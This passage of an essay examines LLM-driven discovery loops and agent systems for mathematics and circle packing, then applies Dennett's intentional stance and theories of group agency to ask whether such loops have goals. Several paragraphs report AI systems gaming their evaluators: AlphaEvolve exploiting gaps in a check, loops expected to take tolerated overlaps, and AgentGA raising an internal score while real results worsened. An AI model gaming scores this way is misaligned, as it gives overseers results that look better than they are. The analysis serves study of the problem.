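The benefit of inheritance is also uncertain. With the same stopping rule, inheritance added 5.37 points on average, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.80 to 12.29. Only the ordering of the three arrangements as a whole is statistically significant. Tan and colleagues call the results descriptive and write that they don't isolate the causal contribution of inheritance. The results all come from one model, one set of tools and one kind of task.

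Agents with an archive beat the solution in their slot 70.7% of the time, compared with 17.8% for agents that started from scratch in the same searches. This difference is not decisive, because an agent that begins with a copy of a good solution has much less left to do.

### A prescribed scientific method

The Little Scientist gives the model more to do than FunSearch does but less freedom than AgentDiscover. The model interprets results and decides what to change, but the scaffold makes it follow the steps of the scientific method in order. The evaluator reports results for each dataset as well as a total. When progress stops, the scaffold brings in a second agent that lacks the history of past experiments and gives it a provocation, such as an assumption to question and an idea from architecture.

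The procedure produced a program called DALE, which looks for the short DNA patterns that proteins bind to. Smith compared it with STREME, a standard tool, on data for 132 proteins, scoring each by how reliably its patterns separated real binding sequences from shuffled ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. DALE averaged 0.842 and STREME 0.803, and DALE ran 11 times faster.

Smith's later ablation casts doubt on crediting this result to the scientific method, as a reader who saw only the result probably would. The full procedure did worse than independent draws from the same model. On separate genomic data, the best program from any version of the loop and the best independent draw scored within 0.002 of each other. Smith concludes that automated research of this kind is "sampling, selection, and remixing", and that agents don't reason beyond what the model learned in training.

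That conclusion is broad for an experiment on one problem. A prescribed sequence of reasoning steps added nothing in that experiment, but this is weaker evidence against systems that let the model choose its own steps.

Evidence from theorem proving also suggests that a simple loop can solve the same problems as an elaborate one. AlphaProof Nexus, another Google DeepMind system, solved nine open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős with a version that combined a shared population of proof sketches, models that ranked them and a specialized prover. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, the simplest version later proved all nine as well, though at greater cost on the hardest. In that version, a model only wrote proof steps, read the proof checker's error messages and tried again. But the full version had attempted 353 problems,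 and a test on the nine it solved can't show how many the simple version would have solved by itself.

### The agents behind the Cohen–Lenstra result

A much larger team of agents produced one of the main mathematical results of December 2026. In some extensions of the ordinary number system, whole numbers can split into primes in more than one way, and the class group measures how badly unique factorization fails. The imaginary quadratic fields are extensions formed by adding the square root of a negative number. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that, for every odd prime ℓ, the number of class group elements whose ℓth power is the identity averages exactly 2 over these fields. Mathematicians had known this for ℓ = 3 since 1971, and Google DeepMind's paper proves it for ℓ = 5.

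The system, Cogentic, runs on an internal version of Gemini 4. 新智元, a Chinese technology outlet, gives the fullest public account of its design in *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). In each round, an orchestrator divides the problem into several directions, and separate provers work on them in parallel. Some reviewers then check each draft for errors, while others compare the round's drafts to find blind spots that the provers share. Both groups treat every step as wrong until it is proved. If a draft fails, the system rechecks any sound intermediate results and stores them in a permanent ledger, which also lists dead ends.

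Cogentic's orchestrator only allocates effort and looks for gaps. It is deliberately barred from guessing the answer or favouring a route, and the provers decide how to attack each direction. In AgentDiscover, by contrast, the search agent both plans the search and writes the candidates.

The best earlier bound allowed the average to grow roughly as the fourth root of the size of the fields. Cogentic first reduced this bound to a power of a logarithm and then to a constant. The research team next directed Cogentic toward the exact value, and it proved that the average is 2. A machine-checked Lean proof covers the main theorems.

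Carlo Pagano, a number theorist at Concordia University and visiting researcher at DeepMind, was the only human collaborator on the mathematics. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that Cogentic made the discovery and the later advances under his guidance. 新智元 emphasizes that Pagano understood the central idea only after the system had the full proof. He then turned the idea into a general method for any odd prime and gave it back to the agents. With it, Cogentic found a new proof of the 1971 theorem and the results of a second paper, and another agent system, Aletheia2, improved the bound for ℓ = 7.

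Pagano's most distinctive contribution was therefore to generalize from a finished proof. Going on from a bound to the exact value was also a human decision, and it changed the goal of the search. However, Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reports that Cogentic needed no human input beyond the initial prompt to prove a better guaranteed running time for factoring whole numbers and to produce a formal version of the proof, which Google had published a week earlier. It is hard to say how much the Cohen–Lenstra result owed to Pagano without a second attempt at the problem that leaves him out.

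### What the model now decides

The systems differ in how many of the scaffold's former decisions they give to the model:

| | FunSearch | AlgoEvo | AgentGA | AgentDiscover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses past work to build on | Fixed rule | Fixed rule, when the agent asks | Fixed rule chooses archives, agent chooses what to read | Agent |
| Decides when to request a score | Scaffold | Agent | Agent | Agent |
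| Writes the lasting memory | Scaffold | Agent and scaffold | Agent's files, which the scaffold copies | Agent and server |
| Ends one run or session | Scaffold | Agent or budget | Agent | Agent or cap |
| Ends the whole search | People or budget | Agent or budget | Fixed rule | Budget |
| Computes the score | Evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator |

Control over memory has changed the most. FunSearch's archive contains programs and scores, and the model cannot leave a message for a later call. An AgentDiscover session can pass on a tool, a lesson or the reason for abandoning an idea to later sessions. A plan can therefore continue beyond the session in which it was made, but only if the next agent reads it and follows it.

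Stopping rules have changed only partly, and AgentGA's long-lived agent suggests why designers might keep some of them. Even AgentDiscover, which lets the agent end a session, uses steering messages to discourage it from stopping before several different ideas have failed.

The last row of the table is the same for all four systems. *AlgoEvo* discards any run in which the agent scores a candidate outside the shared evaluator. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026) takes this separation furthest. Each researcher could set up a team of Gemini 4 agents in any way, from a single agent to a hierarchy, and the project fixed only the specification, the verifier and the shared workflow. Teams could exchange unproven conjectures, but these counted as results only after the verifier accepted them. The researchers had to review only the specification, so a mistake about the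 objective would do the most damage there.

One of AgentGA's competitions shows how a mistake in the evaluator can persist even when the agents are capable. The final test used data from a later period than the training data, but the internal evaluator tested solutions on randomly chosen rows from the training period. Over successive generations, the internal score improved by 10%, while the share of human teams that the solutions beat fell from 31.5% to 26.0%. The agents could read the data, choose their experiments and rewrite the whole solution, but they couldn't change which rows the evaluator used, and its score decided which solutions the next agents inherited.

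## The intentional stance applied to each level of a system

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is the strategy of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent. It offers a way to decide when it is useful to say that a system wants something. In the AgentGA competition where the internal score rose while the real results got worse, it is natural to say that the search wanted the wrong thing. To judge whether that description is useful, we can ask what it helps us predict, and whether a description that doesn't mention wanting would predict the same things as easily.

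### Dennett's three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagined a chess player trying to predict a computer opponent's next move. From the physical stance, the player would predict the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This is possible in principle, but there are far too many variables, so people mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, such as predicting that an unplugged computer won't respond. From the design stance, the player would assume that the machine works as designed and work through its program. The best chess programs of the time were already too complicated for this, even for their designers. That left the intentional stance, from which the player works out the best move, given the rules and goals of chess, and expects the computer to make it.

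The more convenient stances are also riskier. A design-stance prediction fails if the machine malfunctions. An intentional-stance prediction assumes that the computer plays well, so it fails if the machine malfunctions or if its design has a weakness. People can switch stances as their purposes change, taking the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when programming it and the physical stance when repairing it.

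Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, set out the steps of the intentional strategy:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

As a working rule, one treats a system as believing every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. False beliefs and harmful desires need special explanations. One starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers the estimate when the system falls short. The resulting predictions are often coarse. In chess, they may not identify a single move, but they typically narrow the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen.

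In 1971 Dennett claimed only that ascribing beliefs and desires to such systems works, not that they really have them. *True Believers* makes the stronger claim that if this strategy reliably predicts much of a system's behaviour, the system is a believer in the fullest sense, and that there is nothing more to being one.

### Real patterns

This can make goals sound like a convenient fiction. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich 2011, a reprint of an older paper) shows the problem with one of Dennett's own examples. Mary is a woman, Ruth is a robot that runs the same program as Mary, and Sally is a robot that acts as Mary would but computes its responses quite differently. All three look the same from the intentional stance, so ascribing a belief to all of them implies almost nothing about how any of them works. Dennett had called such beliefs "idealized fictions".

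*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) answered by comparing beliefs with centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point that can't be found by cutting an object open, but it represents real forces well. Dennett contrasts it with the centre of all the socks he has ever lost, which is equally well defined but useless.

To explain what makes a pattern real, Dennett used pictures of 900 dots. Each of the ten rows has ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which produces five black bars. Random errors then change some of the dots. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A pattern is real if some description of the data takes fewer bits, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Here one can send the rule for the bars, which is short, and a list of the errors. If each dot has a chance *p* of being wrong, an efficient list takes about

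$$900\left(p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}\right) \text{ bits}$$

Specifying which dots are wrong takes 73 bits when 1% of them are, 730 bits when 25% are, and all 900 when half are, at which point the bars have disappeared. A pattern can therefore be real and still have many exceptions.

Dennett's next example, the Game of Life, is closer to a computer system. It is a grid of cells that are on or off. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the grid's whole future perfectly. The grid could hold a general-purpose computer, made of about 10<sup>13</sup> cells, that runs a chess program. Someone who recognized the program could predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands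 of steps. The prediction might fail if the program plays badly or stray cells break the computer, but it saves an enormous amount of effort. So being able to read every line of a scaffold doesn't by itself rule out that the scaffold has a goal.

Two people can also find different real patterns in the same data. One bets on the bars and accepts frequent losses. The other finds some order among the errors and bets on a complicated rule that fails less often, and both can get rich. Dennett thought that two interpretations of one person could likewise do about equally well overall but disagree about a major decision, and that no deeper fact would settle which one describes the person's real beliefs.

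### From a single model call to the user

The circle-packing systems have five levels at which to try the intentional stance. The comparison with the design stance is rough because there is no numerical measure of goal-directedness, but the levels differ enough for it to be useful.

A single model call receives a program and a request for a better one. The obvious goal to ascribe to it is a larger sum of radii. Language models know about standard optimization software, so one would predict that the model will use it. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) reports that the model's programs for 26 circles fell into two families. Some put circles of equal radius in fixed rows, for example of 6, 5, 6, 5 and 4. Others start from such rows and then adjust the centres and radii with an optimizer from SciPy, a library of numerical routines. The model first wrote a program with SciPy in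 generation 13 of one run, but in another run it kept writing fixed rows for 437 generations.

A rational agent that wanted a larger sum and knew about SciPy wouldn't do that. The design stance explains this case better. A language model continues text in keeping with what came before, and in the slow run the model's own earlier programs were all fixed-row. Someone who spends a minute reading the parent program can predict the next one fairly well. The prompt experiment in *DeltaEvolve* also favours the design stance, because hiding the scores made little difference. It would presumably have made more difference to an agent that cared about the score. Neither stance predicts whether the switch to SciPy comes in generation 13 or after generation 437.

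One can also apply the intentional stance to an evolved program, such as the one in *EvoAlloc* that anneals five starting layouts. If we treat its goal as a large sum of radii for 26 circles, we can predict that spoiling one layout will probably do little harm, because the program keeps the best of the five results. Treating the program this way fails if someone needs 27 circles, since the code fixes the number at 26. From the design stance, we can predict this failure by reading a single line of code. We can also predict that the program will produce the same packing every time, because its random numbers start from a fixed seed. But reading the code doesn't reveal how good that packing is, so we have to run the program or take the intentional stance and assume that it does its job well.

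Some evolved programs only print stored positions, and attributing a goal to them does not help predict what they will do. The same is true of the coin that always lands heads, and of Dennett's example of a lectern said to believe that it is at the centre of the civilized world and to want to stay there.

The intentional stance is most useful for an agent with tools. *Organon* (2026) describes an agent that could change how a circle-packing search worked. After 17 attempts without progress, the agent found that the search stored only programs, whose results depended on timing, so rerunning a program did not reliably reproduce its packing. It stored the best packing directly, checked that it was valid, and gave the centres and radii to every later worker as a minimum to preserve. The search began to improve again in the next interval. Nobody could have deduced this remedy from the goal of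 a larger sum of radii, but someone taking the intentional stance could have predicted that the agent would look for an obstacle and try to remove it. Predicting this from the design stance would require knowing how a neural network gets from a record of failed attempts to a diagnosis.

The same ascription fails for AgentGA's long-lived agent, which in one competition stopped after 29 of 180 permitted attempts. An agent that wanted the highest possible score would have used more of them. Saying that it wanted a respectable score for moderate effort fits this behavior, and may well predict other agents' behavior better. But an observer who revises the goal after every failed prediction is only explaining past behavior, not predicting what the agent will do.

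*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) reports a more controlled test. Agents with different values, such as openness or conservation, improved a packing program on odd numbers of circles from 27 to 99. The researchers then tested the programs on even numbers from 26 to 100, with the score

$$\text{score} = -\log_{10}(\text{relative gap to a reference packing})$$

limited to between 0 and 7. Openness led to an average of 4.85, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.0014%. Agents without assigned values averaged 3.72, or about 0.019%. A placebo made no significant difference, so the content of the values seems to have mattered. Only two of the four sets of values had a significant effect, but for those two, a description of what the agent valued did predict something about the programs it wrote.

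For the whole loop, the goal that predicts best is a high number from the evaluator, which isn't quite the same as a dense packing. Suppose that the evaluator tolerates overlaps of up to 10<sup>-6</sup>. Each of the 26 radii in a valid packing can then grow by half that amount, which adds

$$26 \times 0.5 \times 10^{-6} = 0.000013$$

to the sum. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) lists a sum of 2.635862 for AlphaEvolve's first version and 2.635983 for its second, so the overlaps would be worth about a tenth of that improvement. The intentional stance predicts that a capable loop will take them. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit similar gaps, for example when an evaluator replaced the requirement that a function be positive everywhere with a check at separate points.

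The design stance gives part of this prediction with very little work. Anyone who reads the controller script in Sander's loop can tell that it will keep a program with a higher total even if the program cheats. They can't tell from the script whether such a program will turn up, because that depends on the model. The intentional stance supplies the rest of the prediction by assuming that the loop is good at finding whatever raises the score, and it fails when the loop isn't. During those 437 generations of fixed rows, one call to a standard library could have raised the score considerably, but no part of the loop searched for it.

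The widest level includes the user. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes how mathematicians used AlphaEvolve on a problem in algebraic geometry. AlphaEvolve optimized whatever their evaluator measured, and they spent most of their time revising the evaluator until it matched their mathematical goal. Ascribing that goal to the system that includes such users lets us predict that they will respond to an exploit by writing a new evaluator, and that the best score will then fall. The prediction fails if nobody notices the exploit, as when AgentGA's evaluator kept testing rows from the wrong period. The design stance offers no real alternative at this level, because it would require a detailed account of how the mathematicians' minds work, which nobody has.

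### Different goals at different levels

The loop and the larger system that includes its user can have different goals, and both ascriptions can be useful:

| Event | Loop, if its goal is a high score | Loop with user, if its goal is valid packings |
|---|---|---|
| A program finds a better valid packing | Keeps the program | Keeps the program |
| A program gains 0.000013 from tolerated overlaps | Keeps the program | Tightens the evaluator, and the best score falls |
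| The user needs packings for a rectangle | Continues to pack the square | Replaces the evaluator |

When a run goes well, nearly everything that happens resembles the first row, so we can't tell the two goals apart from a long record of successes. This conflict is milder than the one between Dennett's two interpreters, who disagree about one person. Here the goals are ascribed to different systems, the loop and the larger system made up of the loop and its user, so both ascriptions can be correct.

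Designers sometimes give a session and its loop different goals on purpose. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), the instructions tell each agent to improve the current candidate, end the session and leave the evaluation to another process. Someone who knew only that the loop pursues a high score would wrongly expect an obedient agent to test its change before stopping. Farahbakhsh and colleagues' instructions for AgentDiscover bring the two goals closer together. They describe the session as part of a longer search and ask the agent to explore earlier work before building on it or pursuing its own idea.

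### Pettit's two tests

The philosopher Philip Pettit, who also argues that groups of people can be agents, requires more than a good record of predictions to count a system as an agent. Its behaviour must continue to fit the ascribed goal when the situation changes, and also when the inner states that produce the behaviour change, so that if one inner route to the goal had been missing, another would have taken its place.

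Pettit uses these tests to exclude two systems that could behave exactly like agents. One is a marionette whose every movement comes from an outside operator. Its movements may serve a goal perfectly, but the goal is the operator's. The other is a look-up table, in which somebody has stored a suitable response to every expected situation. If one entry were missing, nothing else in the table would make up for it.

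A look-up table for circle packing would be easy to build. A file with 37 good packings would do very well on the odd numbers of circles in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* but would contain no packings for the even ones. The agents' solvers did well on even numbers too, and some matched the published records there. The solvers therefore pass the test of changed situations, at least within this range of sizes.

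The whole loop passes that test if we take its goal to be a high score, but not if we take its goal to be dense packings, because the loop will pursue whatever a new evaluator rewards.

The evidence is mixed on whether these systems get similar results when their inner workings change. Georgiev and colleagues could beat a published bound with either a cheap model or an expensive one. When Pelleriti and colleagues replayed successful prompts, different programs typically recovered most of the original score. But the loop in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* had no substitute for a SciPy program. Every run that ended above 99% of the reference score relied on one, and the only run that fell short was the one in which the model took longest to write such a program.

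Nobody chooses the loop's individual steps during a run, so it isn't a marionette then. The comparison fits better over a longer period. If users revise the evaluator after every exploit, they supply the goal of finding valid packings, and the loop carries out the search.

### Thermostats and Martians

Dennett was willing to ascribe a few beliefs to a thermostat, but *True Believers* treats these ascriptions as very thin, in reply to the possible objection that his standard is too low to be worth meeting. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment, so little about it is specific to temperature. As the thermostat gained more abilities, such as seeing people shiver, knowing that Winnipeg is cold in December, and buying its own fuel, its inner organization would suit fewer and fewer other jobs, until its states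 could hardly be about anything except heating that room. Dennett saw no particular point along the way at which real belief begins.

By this standard, Sander's controller is close to the plain thermostat. Its problem definition and verifier are in a separate plug-in, so with a different plug-in and starting program, it could search for something unrelated to circles. An agent that has read the problem statement is more likely to notice such a change. If the evaluator began to reward gaps between circles, the agent could find that the scores no longer matched the statement, much as the agent in *Organon* found that stored programs did not reproduce their results.

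Another objection is that the stance makes beliefs depend on the observer. Dennett took up a case from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which Martians are so intelligent that they can predict all human behaviour from physics. To them, people are as simple as thermostats are to engineers, so perhaps from their point of view people have no beliefs. Dennett replied that Martians who tracked only the particles would not see what the different ways of ordering 500 shares of General Motors have in common. A stockbroker can place that order with countless different finger movements and sounds, all with about the same effect on the market. People can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works if they do is an objective fact.

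jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, applied Dennett's ideas to AI and drew a more relative conclusion. In this account there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, only about how well the stance models it for a given observer. A system also stops looking like an agent once somebody understands its mechanics perfectly. The packing program with the fixed seed shows why this is only partly right. Someone who has run it once knows its output exactly and has no need to ascribe a goal. But if most other seeds would lead to packings about as good, that is also a fact about the program, and a single run doesn't reveal it.

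### Predictions in new conditions

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a harder problem in a comment on jbkjr's essay. A common argument for danger from AI is that a system will do something new and catastrophic once deployed, because it is an agent with the wrong goal. But if "agent" only means that the intentional stance predicts the system well, the evidence that the system is an agent comes from situations where no catastrophe was possible. The argument must still explain why the predictions should hold in new situations. Shah thought that the stance explains the human concept of agency but can't be the basis of the argument about danger. That argument needs something else, such as knowledge of the system's mechanism, trends in experimental results, or an analysis of what training tends to produce.

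jbkjr replied that one can require the ascribed goals to predict behaviour in unfamiliar conditions too. Finding goals that do so takes further assumptions about how the system works inside, but these add to the intentional stance without replacing it. Shah agreed. The exchange therefore leaves Dennett's account of the concept intact and takes away any automatic inference from past success to future behaviour.

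For packing programs, the further evidence is easy to get. A table of stored packings and a general solver may have the same record on odd numbers, but anyone who opens the two files can tell which will handle 50 circles. Nobody can yet read a language model's mechanism nearly as well. Dennett described intentional explanation as a loan of intelligence, which a theorist has to repay by finding a mechanism that does the work without any intelligence of its own. Such a mechanism is easy to find for much of what the scaffold and the evaluator do. Nobody has yet found one for the model, which is also why the intentional stance is so useful for an agent session.

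List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence of agency rather than as its definition. If people can't adequately explain what a system does without ascribing beliefs and goals to it, this is evidence that it is an agent, just as the success of explanations that use gravity is evidence for gravity. A lower-level description of the system doesn't refute this, since humans are agents even though their cells have no intentions. List would ascribe agency to the AI system as a whole and not to the computer that runs it.

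List's account of free will also requires that the agent has alternatives to choose from and that its intentions make a difference to what it does. An intention makes a difference if the agent would not have acted that way without it, and would still act that way with it in similar circumstances. The experiment with agents' values comes fairly close to testing this, because it changed something like a motive and measured what happened to the programs.

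The levels of a packing system can be distinguished reasonably well by whether explaining their behaviour requires attributing goals to them. Sander's controller can be explained without a goal, and so can an evolved program if someone is willing to read it, but an agent that diagnoses a faulty archive probably can't be at present. List's proposal also partly answers Shah, since a real capacity is more likely to persist in new conditions than a mere regularity in past behaviour. But an explanation can be indispensable only because nobody has a better one, or only for a narrow range of behaviour. The chess computers of 1971 met the standard in practice because even their designers could not predict them in any other way, yet they had no goals away from the chessboard.

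## Whether a whole can have goals that its parts lack

We can best predict what a selection loop will do by assuming its goal is a high score, but none of its parts may have that goal. If none does, it can seem that the loop can't have it either.

The claim that a whole can have goals its parts lack has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, a whole can have a goal that none of its parts has, though the parts may have other goals. In the strong version, a whole can have a goal even if its parts have none. A company that aims to enter a new market while its employees mostly aim to get paid would support the weak version. A person would support the strong version, assuming that neurons have no goals.

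Conversely, parts can clearly have goals when the whole has none. Each pedestrian on a busy street is going somewhere, but the pedestrians as a group have no destination.

### Composition and division

The fallacy of composition is to infer that a whole has a property just because its parts have it. For example, each pedestrian on a street may be going somewhere, but it does not follow that the pedestrians together are going somewhere. The fallacy of division is the same mistake made from whole to parts. Some properties do carry over. If every part of a machine is steel, the machine is steel, but a machine whose parts are all light may still be heavy. The inference is therefore justified only if there is reason to think the property carries over.

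For goals, the two inferences that matter are logically equivalent:

$$\big(\text{no part has } G \Rightarrow \text{the whole lacks } G\big) \iff \big(\text{the whole has } G \Rightarrow \text{some part has } G\big)$$

Someone who looks for the part of a loop that "really" has the goal is assuming that if the whole has a goal, one of its parts must have it too. Others say that the loop can't want anything because it is only a model, a scorer and a comparison, and so infer that the whole lacks goals from the fact that its parts lack them. Neither inference is valid without further argument, but this doesn't show that any whole has a goal that its parts lack. That claim needs a positive case.

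Dennett's work in the 1970s on how to explain a mind gives one example of a whole with goals that its parts lack. He argued that a theorist can explain intelligent behaviour by a team of smaller agents inside the head, as long as each is less capable than the whole. Otherwise the explanation would be circular, since each agent would need the same explanation. A theorist can divide a chess player into a part that proposes moves and a part that judges positions, then divide the second into parts that count pieces and check whether the king is exposed. The division continues until the remaining jobs, such as answering yes or no, are so simple that a switch can do them without beliefs or goals.

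Anyone who thinks people have goals but neurons don't has therefore accepted the strong version. But most arrangements of switches have no goals, so the argument shows only that some arrangement can be enough to produce them. It is also incomplete for language models, because nobody can yet describe most of the jobs done between a model's arithmetic and the programs it writes.

### Optimization without a separate optimizer

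*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of configurations, its basin of attraction, toward a much smaller set of target configurations, and continues to do so after disturbances. The system includes both the thing being changed and whatever changes it, so the paper does not try to single out a part that does the optimizing.

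One example is a program that finds the square root of two by making (x<sup>2</sup> − 2)<sup>2</sup> as small as possible. At each step, the program moves its current estimate a little way down the slope of this function:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - 0.001 \cdot 4x_k\,(x_k^2 - 2)$$

An estimate of 1 becomes 1.004 and then rises slowly toward 1.41421. If somebody overwrites it with 3 along the way, the next step gives 2.916, and the program still reaches the same answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong result after such interference. The program does not recover from every value, however. From −1 it goes to the negative root, and from anything above about 22.4 each step overshoots by more than the last.

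In this example, one can at least separate the estimate from the code that updates it, but one can't divide a tree this way. A tree grows toward its full size from a seed, a sapling or even a stump, but no part of it does the growing while another part gets grown. Natural selection explains where the seed came from, but it doesn't make this particular tree grow. DNA can't make it grow without the machinery of the cell and the water and energy that the rest of the tree collects.

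Flint used the same idea to answer a puzzle from the researcher Daniel Filan. A person trying to make money would fail without a liver, so is the liver an optimizer with the goal of making money? Flint thought that this question has no answer, just as there is no answer to whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. We can say only that the liver is necessary for the whole system to reach its target.

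A circle-packing loop fits the definition fairly well. If someone deleted the best program from its archive, the loop would probably find another of similar quality, as the replayed prompts in Pelleriti and colleagues' experiment suggest. The loop is also easy to retarget, which Flint treats as a separate property, because reversing the sign of the score is enough. Similarly, a tiny change to the memory of a robot that moves a vase can give it a new destination, but no tiny change will make a ball in a valley roll to a different place. One can separate the packing from the machinery that improves it, but asking whether the model, the evaluator or the selection rule does the improving is much like asking whether a person's liver pursues the person's goals.

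The definition is very permissive, because it also covers a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley. Flint accepted this and treated the difference as one of degree. A barrier would stop the ball, but a robot built to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over. Flint also classified the tree as an optimizing system but not as a goal-directed agent. The account therefore shows that a whole can reliably reach a target that no part aims at. Whether that target counts as a goal depends on how many kinds of disturbance the system can overcome, and the ball can overcome very few.

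### A verdict that no judge accepts

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organized groups are agents in their own right. Much of their case rests on the discursive dilemma, a problem that arises when a group votes on connected questions. Suppose that a defendant is liable only if a contract was binding and the defendant broke it, and that three judges vote as follows:

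| | The contract was binding | The defendant broke it | The defendant is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority isn't, since it accepts both requirements and rejects what follows from them. A judge can hold four consistent combinations of views, so there are 64 possible panels of three judges. Six of them produce the dilemma, so it would arise about 9% of the time if all panels were equally likely.

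The court needs a rule that restores consistency, and *Redundant Group Agency* (Moen, 2019) describes the main options. Under the premise-based procedure, the judges vote only on the two requirements, and those votes determine the verdict. The defendant is then liable, although two of the three judges disagree. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the judges vote on the verdict and the defendant wins, but the court must then reject one of the requirements, and the procedure doesn't determine which. The judges can also look at the combined result, deliberate, and change their votes until the court's position is consistent.

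Suppose that liability has a third requirement, that the breach caused a loss, and that each of the three judges rejects a different requirement. Every requirement then passes by two votes to one, so a court using the premise-based procedure finds the defendant liable, although no judge thinks so. The same can happen with goals. If the directors of a company vote separately on whether demand will grow, whether credit is available and whether a site is suitable, the company may start to build a factory that no director favours.

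The votes and the rule fully determine the court's position. But the court's view of the verdict doesn't depend only on the judges' views of the verdict, so List and Pettit think one has to treat the court as a unit that keeps its own judgments consistent.

Moen disputes this because members may vote strategically. In the case with two requirements, suppose Judge B cares mainly about the outcome. Under the premise-based procedure, B can make the defendant win by also voting that the contract wasn't binding, which B doesn't believe. The court then rejects that requirement, although two of its judges think it holds. An observer can explain this by asking what each judge wants, but not by treating the court as a truth-seeking agent. Moen concludes that treating groups as agents helps to predict their behavior reliably only in ideal circumstances.

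A supporter of group agency can reply that people also form false beliefs for bad reasons and are still agents. More importantly for AI, Moen's argument applies only if the parts have their own goals. A program that checks whether circles overlap has no preference among packings, so it has no reason to misreport. Misreporting would be more of a risk in a team of agents with different instructions.

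*The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) raises the objection that talk of group agents is convenient shorthand for people who coordinate their intentions, and that convenience doesn't make anything exist. Spiegel compares such talk to the laws of thermodynamics, which are simpler than a description of every particle but can be replaced by statistical mechanics. The comparison supports the objection less than it first appears to, because a property can depend entirely on the parts and still belong only to the whole. A gas has a temperature, for example, even though a single molecule doesn't.

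Another of Spiegel's points is harder to answer. List and Pettit compare members of a group to neurons, but they admit that people attribute beliefs and desires to both groups and their members, and not to neurons. The court is therefore evidence only for the weak version, since its judges have many goals and it could not work without those goals.

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) extended the account to machines. In this account, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. These conditions don't depend on what the agent is made of, so List regards a group agent as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on social hardware. Not every collective qualifies. When workers go on strike or villagers cooperate to provide a public good, they achieve something together, but the agents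 are still the individuals.

List offers no counterpart of the discursive dilemma for AI, but doesn't think one is necessary. The dilemma removes the suspicion that a court's attitudes are just its judges' attitudes, which might arise because the judges' votes make up the court's verdict. An AI system's designers cause it to be as it is but aren't parts of it, so the same suspicion doesn't arise. This argument works for a selection loop that runs by itself, but the wider system that includes the loop's users has people as parts, much as a court does.

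### Goals that come from somebody else

Even if a loop behaves as though it had a goal, one might say that the goal belongs to the person who wrote the evaluator. Philosophers distinguish between intrinsic intentionality, which is meaning that a state has for the system itself, and derived intentionality, which is meaning that others give it. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) illustrates the distinction with a thermometer that reads 22 °C. The number means something only to the thermometer's users, so a wrong reading is just a malfunction, whereas a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard has made a mistake.

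Keshet argues that a language model, like a thermometer, doesn't make choices. It computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text and then draws one at random, and a random draw isn't a choice. Some reasoning systems generate several answers and pick one, but Keshet points out that they usually pick by likelihood, by agreement among the answers or by a score that somebody else has defined. The last method describes a selection loop well, since the loop's scores come from a program that a person wrote.

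List answers a similar objection with an analogy to parents and children. Parents shape their children a great deal, but an adult child is a separate agent, and the parents usually aren't responsible for what the child does. A goal can likewise belong to an agent even if something else produced it. Human desires have a history that nobody chose, but few people conclude that hunger belongs to natural selection rather than to the hungry person.

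The analogy is imperfect because the user of a loop can replace its goal at any time by editing a file, whereas parents can't do this to an adult child. But a loop's goal can also depart from its author's goal while the file stays the same, as it did when AlphaEvolve exploited the evaluator in the triangle problem. Keshet could call this a malfunction, like the thermometer's wrong reading. But the search found points where the evaluator's error was largest, and a badly calibrated thermometer has no process for finding larger errors. This behavior is predictable from the goal of a high score but not from the researchers' goal.

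Keshet's main topic is moral responsibility, where the objection is much stronger because nobody could sensibly blame the loop for the false result. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), go further and deny that agency is a property anyone can locate in a system. They regard it as something people attribute to one another in social life, under conditions that vary between societies. They also warn that companies may benefit when the public sees a model as an agent, because blame can then move from the developers to an opaque network.

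That is a good reason to use the word carefully, but a loop may still have a goal in the thinner sense of an outcome that it would keep pursuing if circumstances changed. Saying that the loop pursues a high score directs attention to the evaluator and the people who wrote it. List is willing to hold some AI systems responsible, but still assigns responsibility to people who knowingly operate, authorize or design them.

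### Markets and bundles of services

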